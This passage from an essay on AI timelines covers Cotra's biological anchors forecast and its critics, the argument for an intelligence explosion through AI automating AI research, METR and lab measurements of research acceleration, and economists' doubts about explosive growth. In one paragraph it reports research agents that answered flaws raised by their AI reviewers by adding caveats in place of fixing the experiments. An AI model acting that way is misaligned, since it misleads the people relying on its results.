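| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the medium-horizon anchor required about 100 billion times more.

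Three trends would close the gap. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the calculation needed, up to a limit that varied by anchor. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

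A simplified version shows how these trends lead to a date. Cotra started from 10^17 operations per dollar in 2020 and expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. By 2050 the price has halved 12 times, so a dollar buys 4 × 10^20 operations. If algorithms improve at the same rate, each of those operations does the work of 4,000 in 2020. Spending levels off at about $500 billion. Multiplying these gives

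4 × 10^20 × 4,000 × 5 × 10^11 = 8 × 10^35

This is more than the medium-horizon anchor requires and less than the long-horizon one. The anchors whose requirements are met have 60% of the weight. Cotra's full model, which spreads each anchor over a wide range and limits algorithmic progress, gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

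### How a few inputs move the date

Cotra considered the horizon her largest uncertainty. In the simplified version, training becomes affordable in 2037 under the short-horizon anchor, 2044 under the medium one and 2054 under the long one. Later evidence favours the shorter horizons. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites measurements by the evaluator METR showing that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and had almost reached tasks that take a full day. Developers did most of these systems' initial training on predicting the next piece of text, so the systems evidently didn't need trillions of hour-long examples to become competent at hour-long tasks.

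The rate of progress turned out to matter more. Alexander used a review by John Crox to compare the forecasts with events. Cotra, and Davidson in his 2023 successor to her model, had expected effective computing power (hardware adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%.

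By Alexander's reckoning the distance to cover was about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase. If growth started in 2020 and never slowed, it would get there in these years:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rates throughout | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Actual hardware and spending, forecast algorithms | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | 2038 |
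| Forecast hardware and spending, actual algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Actual rates throughout | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by nearly nine years. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other input. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Alexander explains the error by arguing that matching an old system was an easy task on which the large gains had already been made, while frontier algorithms still had much more room to improve.

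Cotra had revised her own forecast well before this comparison. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change in her median in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, equal to about eight years of falling prices. A change in how she imagined the first transformative system mattered more. She had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but by 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could then help automate the rest. That is easier to achieve, and she thought short training examples might suffice.

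*Takeoff speeds update* reran Davidson's model with newer data and brought its date for full automation of the economy forward even further, from about 2040 to 2030. The rerun corrects how fast computing and algorithms advance, but it can't confirm that full automation requires a trillionfold increase, because no one has yet achieved an increase that large.

### Is the brain relevant at all?

Yudkowsky thinks the method would have failed even with better inputs. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless. He argues that they use calculation just as differently, and that people find the comparison of computing power more convincing only because they know less about it.

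Yudkowsky also argued that any such estimate would err in a predictable direction, because knowledge accumulates and researchers keep finding methods that need less computing power than the one a forecaster has in mind. He thought a steady rate of algorithmic progress doesn't capture this, because new methods do things that old ones can't do with any reasonable amount of computing power. If algorithms had merely doubled in efficiency every two or three years, researchers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a top Go professional in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power, which Yudkowsky plainly thought was impossible.

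He also mocked Cotra's 2020 report for fitting "Platt's law", which holds that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. The report put it in 2050. The law is named after the writer Charles Platt.

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread what the estimate was for. Cotra argued that once brute-force training becomes affordable, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. She didn't assume that anyone would use brute force. The date is therefore a soft upper limit, and a discovery that makes AI cheaper would bring the date forward without refuting the estimate. Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with Platt's law, because his own median was 40 years away and other people using the same model had medians of 15 years or less. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 had been impressively close, compared with the common view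 that nothing of the kind was coming.

This reply answers the 20-watt comparison reasonably well. An upper limit requires only that enough training would eventually succeed, even if brains and computers work differently. Yudkowsky doubted even that, and in 2021 he suspected that a scaled-up version of the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since gone far past that point, though they changed the training methods as well as the size. But the reply also makes Cotra's report somewhat less useful, because an upper limit around 2050 is compatible with a date of 2030, and Cotra had presented the result as a rough central estimate.

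The two sides still disagree about whether the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected has appeared since 2021. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no such shift. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points to models that do much more calculation while answering a question, which yielded large gains without correspondingly larger training runs. By its figures, GPT-5 took perhaps 5 × 10^25 operations to train, against 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. A commenter objected that the extra calculation used in answering soon costs more than hiring a person. The change still matters for the forecast because Cotra's model measured progress by training alone.

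The same rebuttal criticises averaging the anchors. Rough estimates work when each input is slightly wrong, because the errors partly cancel. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two, the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. Averaging doesn't help when an input has no bearing on the question, and more than 90% of the evolution anchor consists of calculation by nematode worms. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date by itself. The worms therefore barely affect the date, but the other anchors also added little except an appearance of thoroughness.

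### Was 2050 a serious error?

Yudkowsky reopened the dispute in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He accused Open Philanthropy of using bad reasoning to reach a median forecast of 30 years or more and letting that forecast control the funding of AI safety research. He asked anyone with contrary evidence to share it.

A respondent with inside knowledge accepted 30 years as a fair summary of the foundation's view around 2020, but said its other reports pointed to both longer and shorter timelines. Another said that most of the foundation's safety funding had targeted scenarios in which AI arrived sooner than that. The philosopher Toby Ord disputed a related charge, that the effective altruists around him in Oxford had shared the long timelines. In 2017 he had asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without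 seeing one another's. The median years of the eight curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, which gives a group median of 2034.

Ord's figures are good evidence that, three years before Cotra published her model, informed people near Open Philanthropy expected AGI much sooner than it predicted. The figures can't show what the foundation's managers believed. They also don't prove that intuition beats modelling, since the eight answers span 55 years and 2034 hasn't arrived.

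One defence of Cotra was that outsiders had done worse. She had forecast a $1 billion training run for 2025. In 2022 a panel of superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050.

Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was seriously wrong by any standard. Whether the median date was also wrong is less settled than either side tends to assume, because critics are comparing it with newer forecasts and not with an outcome. One participant in the dispute pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, and that his own median under this definition was still around 2045. An economy growing at 20–30% a year is a much later milestone than a machine that can do AI research, so someone could expect AGI in 2030 and still think 2050 is about right for the event Cotra described.

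### If the growth in computing slows

Recent growth can't continue for long, because it depends heavily on spending. One percent of United States output is about $300 billion. A training budget of $1 billion in 2025 that doubled every year would reach about that level in 2033, and after that it could grow only as fast as the economy unless it took a larger share of output. Electricity sets a similar limit. A one-gigawatt data centre that doubled in size every year would draw about 1,000 gigawatts after ten years, roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. More efficient chips would delay this only slightly at that pace. Chip factories, power stations and grid connections also take years to build.

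Prices may not keep falling either. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mainly restates the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors per chip, will continue. Alexander thinks AGI will probably arrive before the trend breaks, in which case the objection hardly matters. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that growth in computing will begin to slow around 2029.

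How much a slowdown delays the date depends on how much more computing power is needed. The next table assumes that effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2029. After that, in the second and third rows, hardware improves only through lower prices, which halve every two and a half years. The first column of dates uses Alexander's trillionfold increase. The second uses an increase a hundred times larger, close to Cotra's long-horizon anchor.

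| After 2029 | Trillionfold increase | Hundred-trillionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2032 | 2034 |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms still improve threefold a year | 2034 | 2037 |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms improve by 30% a year | 2041 | 2049 |

A halt in spending growth therefore delays the date by only two or three years if algorithms keep improving at their recent rate. If their progress slows to the rate Cotra originally assumed, the date moves nine to fifteen years later, and with the longer distance it returns almost to 2050. The third row is a real possibility because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and they could run fewer if computing power were short. How much this would slow them depends partly on how much of the research AI systems can do themselves.

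## The argument from machines that improve machines

If AI systems do AI research, better systems should speed up that research, and faster research should produce better systems sooner. I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published measurements of how far along it is.

### From Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. The argument has a gap, because each machine could improve on the last by a smaller margin. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving every time, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If every gain is 10%, fifty generations multiply the original ability by 117.

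Chalmers closed the gap in 2010 with an explicit assumption. He argued separately for the arrival of AI, the step to AI+ (smarter than any person) and the step to AI++ (far beyond that).

He argued that AI will arrive because the brain is a machine, which engineers will eventually be able to emulate. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate designers should manage it too. The argument needs only a machine that behaves intelligently enough to do research, so it isn't affected by the common objection that an emulated brain would not really think or be conscious.

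The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to produce something far cleverer. Programmers, however, can improve a program, and developers can train a larger network for longer. Chalmers called methods that can be improved in this way "extendible" and expected AI to come from one of them. He accepted that copying a brain might not be extendible, since a perfect copy is only as clever as the original.

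The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's version lacked this assumption, which rules out the shrinking gains. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their brains presumably differed only modestly, but what they could design differed enormously. This comparison is reasonable evidence about differences within the human range, but weak evidence about machines far above that range, which may already have made all the easy discoveries.

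Every step carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as people banning further development or machines not wanting successors. Chalmers thought the motivational ones more likely to prevent an explosion. He distinguished defeaters from obstacles that would make a premise false, such as a ceiling on intelligence or steeply diminishing returns. For example, a treaty that stopped AI research in 2030 would prevent the explosion without refuting his argument.

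Neither version yields a date, which depends on when machines can do the research and how fast the loop then runs. In 1996 Yudkowsky gave a simple example of how fast it could run. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and the infinite series ends after four years. The calculation assumes that later doublings take no more work than the first.

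### When the loop speeds up

Economists have a formula that drops this assumption:

growth rate of A = R^L × A^(−D)

A is the level of technology, which here means how capable and efficient AI systems are, and R is research effort. L is the return to effort. If L is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. L is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. D measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and is 0 if they don't get harder to find.

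While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it, better AI amounts to more or better researchers, so R can grow in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = A^(L−D)

Progress speeds up only if L exceeds D. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if D is larger, every doubling takes longer than the last. The difference L − D plays the same part as B in the equation for economic growth, so the same formula gives the time left. One doubling a year is a continuous growth rate of 0.69. With L − D at 0.2,

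time left = 1/(0.2 × 0.69) ≈ 7.2 years

| Years taken, starting at one doubling a year | L − D = 0.2 | L − D = 0 | L − D = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| First ten doublings | 5.4 | 10 | 21.6 |
| All doublings | 7.2 | no limit | no limit |

An observer would struggle to tell the three columns apart after a year. The first column would reach its limit in 2037 if machines took over AI research in 2030, or in 2052 if they took over in 2045. In the last column, the pace of improvement falls forever, but technology still improves a thousandfold in about 22 years.

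### What L and D might be

Nobody has watched machines do all the research in a field, so estimates come from human research. If a field advances steadily while its research effort grows, the extra effort must be just cancelling the growing difficulty. In that case

L/D = growth rate of the technology / growth rate of research effort

and a loop accelerates if this ratio is above 1.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, gives figures for both. Research effort on computer chips grew about 7% a year from the early 1970s, while the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 5, far above the threshold. For the United States economy as a whole, the ratio is about 0.3.

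AI software seems to lie between these extremes. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the ratio at about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The middle value implies acceleration, but much of the range does not. The ratio also doesn't determine the speed. At a ratio of 1.2, the limit is 7 years away if L is 1.2 and D is 1, but 14 years away if L is 0.6 and D is 0.5.

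Historical ratios can also make the loop look stronger than it is. Computer vision researchers had more and more chips for their experiments, while an AI that improves only its own software has only the existing chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, holding the chips fixed halves L, and the ratio for computer vision drops from 1.4 to 0.7. Davidson and Houlden estimate the ratio for a fixed stock of chips and still put the middle value above 1, partly because better algorithms make AI researchers cleverer as well as cheaper to run. That correction is plausible, but it is based more on judgement than on measurement, and it is large enough to change whether the ratio exceeds 1.

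### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence of a runaway and gives several reasons not to expect one. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. His leading example is the chip industry, which by 2014 needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling transistor counts on schedule.

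The figure is right, but the example supports Thorstad's argument poorly. It shows that D is above 0, but the loop stops only if D is above L, and in the chip industry L was about five times D. If transistors had designed their own successors, growth would have accelerated. The economy-wide ratio of 0.3 would support his argument much better, if AI research turns out to resemble the average industry.

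He also points to bottlenecks, because no process can go much faster than its slowest part. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project is only twice as fast. Researchers can escape some of this by changing how they work, for example by writing code to test ideas they would once have argued about. The evaluator METR (2026) estimated the effect for Anthropic, where researchers were producing eight times as much code. If coding had been half the job, a standard economic model that allows some substitution gives

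8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the output per researcher

This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that AI helps with nothing else. Waiting for experiments to finish is harder to avoid, and so are bottlenecks outside AI research, such as building power stations.

Thorstad's third reason is physical limits. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and chip factories become more expensive with each generation. A ceiling certainly exists, but its height matters more. If AI software can improve 100,000-fold before reaching the ceiling, it would get there in 6.5 years with L − D at 0.2, compared with 16.6 years at a steady doubling every year. Most people would call that an intelligence explosion, though a finite one. A ceiling only ten times the present level would leave room for hardly any explosion.

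Thorstad's subtlest objection is that enormous increases in inputs have produced small increases in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. But whether a linear gain is small depends on the units. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, at any level of skill, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The same is true of AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen fairly steadily, but according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, every five-point rise has come with a doubling in the length of task a model can do reliably. Neither measure can therefore settle whether returns are weak, as Thorstad argues, or strong. The loop requires better AI to supply more useful research effort,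 and people can look for that in the research itself.

### Longer tasks

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can do. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, tries AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

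In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At this pace they would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in another 22 months, around autumn 2028.

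The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. METR treats the times people take on tasks as exact, although some come from very few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3, but that would move the projected date for a horizon of one working year by only about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two are equal steps on METR's chart.

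A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a program scores them, that no other agents take part and that mistakes seldom have consequences. METR has started to add tasks that need judgement, and models do much worse on them. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result.

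The time horizon is thus good evidence that AI can supply one kind of research labour, and that this supply is growing quickly. It does not indicate how much faster research goes as a result.

### The working day at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures from its researchers' real work. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

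OpenAI's second, more detailed *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

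These horizons are much shorter than METR's. OpenAI's agents completed just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while the best public models completed half of METR's tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours. Naam sees this as proof that the famous charts are misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He expects the gap between benchmarks and real work to keep widening.

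Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert working on familiar code can be up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. Researchers also give agents vague or impossible requests, which Naam tries to correct for. He is right that 27 hours doesn't mean "three days of a researcher's job". But a success rate that doubles in seven months on real tasks is fast progress, and it weakens the suspicion that AI has only become good at tests.

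OpenAI's figures mostly measure activity. The company expects overall progress to lag behind them because research has many other bottlenecks. People still choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and a loop that runs without people would need machines to do this too.

### Can AI choose what to try?

An AI that chose its experiments well would ease Thorstad's bottleneck. If experiments are the scarce input, learning as much from half as many would in effect double the supply of chips.

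In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents' judgement. The team took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use and extra credits for computing. They read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

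The agents' logs are more informative than their scores. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers pointed out flaws, they added caveats instead of fixing the experiments. They finished with more than half the money unspent, so more computing power would not have helped them much.

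The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has since released a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. Similar weaknesses have disappeared quickly before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can reproduce published research from the original code and data, in which the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. But a reproduced result is far easier to check than a good idea, so developers can't simply train models on open-ended research in the same way. The study is therefore modest evidence that in mid-2026 agents could not yet run the loop by themselves, but it doesn't show how long that will last.

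### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Machines can begin to speed up their own improvement before they run the process alone, as long as they help enough. The most direct evidence that this has happened is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores, training data and staff surveys, and it interviewed about fifteen key staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if progress were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

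METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speed-up. Its best guess was that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

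Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the most important point. Naam doubts the usual reading, noting that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The rise in the index is fairly well established, but the 80% is an informed guess that the public can't check.

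If METR is right, AI must be multiplying research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much. Progress comes from training compute as well as from better algorithms. If training compute hasn't sped up and algorithms account for between half and two-thirds of progress, they must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widened this to between 2 and 3. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up:

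2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra settled on roughly 10 times as much, close to the 12 times that staff reported. The agreement is encouraging but tentative, because the staff figure comes from informal polls and labour and experiments are assumed to be equally important. If experiments matter more, the required labour is higher.

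Cotra's calculation also suggests that a doubling of pace does not prove the loop sustains itself. A laboratory could double its pace once by handing its coding to AI, then slow down as ideas became harder to find. It can stay at twice its old pace only if the help from AI grows each year. To accelerate further, it needs that help to grow faster than ideas get harder to find, which is the condition that L exceed D. Cotra thinks compounding is a reasonable default and notes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress is too little to distinguish compounding from a one-time increase.

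Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and considers what the assessment shows about each. More capable AI evidently provides far more research labour than he had expected. More labour also increases the total research effort, even when computing power doesn't speed up with it. This rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour would have achieved almost nothing, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still become a bottleneck later. He changed his view only a little on the last link, which is how much progress each doubling of effort produces. L and D enter at this link, and he thinks an intelligence explosion still might or might not happen.

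METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more information arrived. Even if it was right, twelve months is too short for the worked example above, in which the loop takes seven years to reach its limit.

A singularity by mid-century is easier to reach if L exceeds D, but very fast change doesn't require that condition. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if progress then stopped accelerating. At that pace, the 24 years to 2050 would bring as much progress as 48 to 72 years at the old rate.

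## Whether capable AI would transform the economy by 2050

Laboratories could automate AI research in the 2030s, and the economy could still be growing by only a few percent a year in 2050. Many economists expect roughly this. Most of them accept that AI will keep improving but doubt that cheap intelligence can speed up an economy in which so much else stays slow.

### Weak links

People now have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as in the early 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive. The comparison comes from Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist who went on leave in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, as quoted in Money.it's *Perché l'impatto dell'AI sulla crescita economica sarà molto limitato?* Electric light, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived while US income per head was growing steadily at about 2% a year, and none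 of them changed that rate.

Jones's explanation is that tasks depend on one another, so the slowest ones limit the whole economy. Economists call them weak links. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with one worker on each, and total output is the harmonic mean of what the ten tasks produce:

output = 10 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀)

Here y₁ is the output of one task, y₂ of another, and so on. Initially every y is 1, so total output is 1. Machines then do nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. Those nine terms fall to zero, the tenth is still 1, and total output rises to 10. If the nine displaced workers all move to the tenth task, it produces 10 units instead of 1, and total output reaches 100. After that, output grows only if people get better at the tenth task, however capable the machines become.

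| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers in the other tasks get no help | Output if all workers move to the other tasks | Average growth if the move takes from 2026 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3% a year |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 21% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 47% a year |

The example is generous to AI, since nothing becomes completely free and a redundant programmer can't become a nurse overnight. But it also shows that weak links limit how large the economy can get, and that growth can be very fast on the way there. A hundredfold rise by 2050 would look like a singularity to anyone living through it. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports model runs in which growth passes 20% a year with only about 30% of tasks automated. Growth this fast is also possible in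 the table. If 30% of tasks became free within three years and the workers moved at once, output would double, growing about 27% a year, and then the boom would end.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti get far smaller numbers from the same idea. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they find that AI might make output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. We can't tell from the equation which result is right, because the results depend almost entirely on how many tasks machines take over and how soon.

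### If machines do the last tasks too

Once machines do every task, the number of workers no longer limits output, because the economy can build more machines. Growth then depends on how much of its output the economy reinvests:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machinery − share of machinery that wears out

Suppose each dollar of machinery produces 33 cents of output a year, owners reinvest a quarter of that output, and 5% of the machinery wears out each year. The economy then grows by about 3% a year, an ordinary rate. If owners reinvest 60%, it grows by 15%. If they reinvest a quarter but better technology triples what each machine produces, it grows by 20%. Full automation therefore removes the limit on growth but doesn't make growth explosive unless people invest far more than usual or the machines keep getting better.

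The machines could keep getting better if AI also did the research. According to the unsigned essay *productivity growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that growth can become explosive when AI helps to produce ideas, but only if no essential step in the research stays with people. A single human step would act like the tenth task in the example. In an article that 冷眸 (2026) published in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*, Charles Jones writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, though he expects this to take decades.

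People may keep doing some tasks, such as performing ballet, because customers value them partly for being done by a person. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls such services the "relational sector" in Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. This demand is a good reason to expect human jobs to survive, but a weak reason to expect slow growth by 2050. If only 1% of tasks stayed human, the ceiling in the example would be 10,000 times today's output.

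### When computing gets cheaper, do people spend more on it?

The harmonic mean assumes that people can't easily replace what is still expensive with more of what has become cheap. Economists measure this with an elasticity. When the price of computing halves, a buyer who used to spend $100 has an elasticity above 1 if they buy three times as much and spend $150, and below 1 if they buy one and a half times as much and spend $75.

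John Quiggin, an Australian economist, applied this to the singularity in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes a growing share of the economy until the whole economy grows at the pace of computing. If it is below 1, computing becomes almost free and hardly matters. Growth stays at its familiar rate only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

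The elasticity of substitution between tasks has a large effect on output. Suppose machines become a thousand times more productive at 90% of tasks and nobody changes jobs. Output rises about tenfold if the elasticity is one half, as in the harmonic mean, 500-fold if it is 1, and about 800-fold if it is 2.

In October, Quiggin reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) as a reply to economists debating AI and growth, because he thought it already contained the analysis they needed. A month later, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applied it to the AI boom. For decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that computing's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. AI is now getting much cheaper to use and demand is growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to pay for the data centres. Quiggin finds it slightly more plausible that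 AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others unchanged, in which case most of the money in data centres would be lost. He adds that no one can tell for sure.

Hanson similarly argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias) that a country couldn't get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling mathematical advice, because the world wants very little of it. He also notes that total pay for programmers hasn't noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI made them much more productive. That evidence is ambiguous, since firms may be spending the money on AI instead.

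The elasticity argument works well for a product that only gets cheaper, but less well for AI, which keeps gaining new abilities. We can infer little from demand for chatbots about demand for a machine that can build a house, because nobody has been able to buy one at any price. Quiggin allowed for this in 2005, when he refused to rule out very fast growth and thought even a small chance of it worth planning for.

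### Nordhaus looks for signs

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. According to *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (C C, 2018), he reasoned in a 2015 paper that machines would replace labour faster and faster before a singularity, so productivity would have to accelerate. Instead, productivity had long been weak, and unemployment showed no systematic rise.

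Updating the productivity figures would probably not change his conclusion. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* reports that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI was not yet in the productivity statistics and that most firms using it saw no real gains. The economist Justin Wolfers thinks there is a good case that this is a transformative moment, and also a good case that it hasn't shown up yet. He describes looking for AI in the data as squinting in Platypus Economics' *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*.

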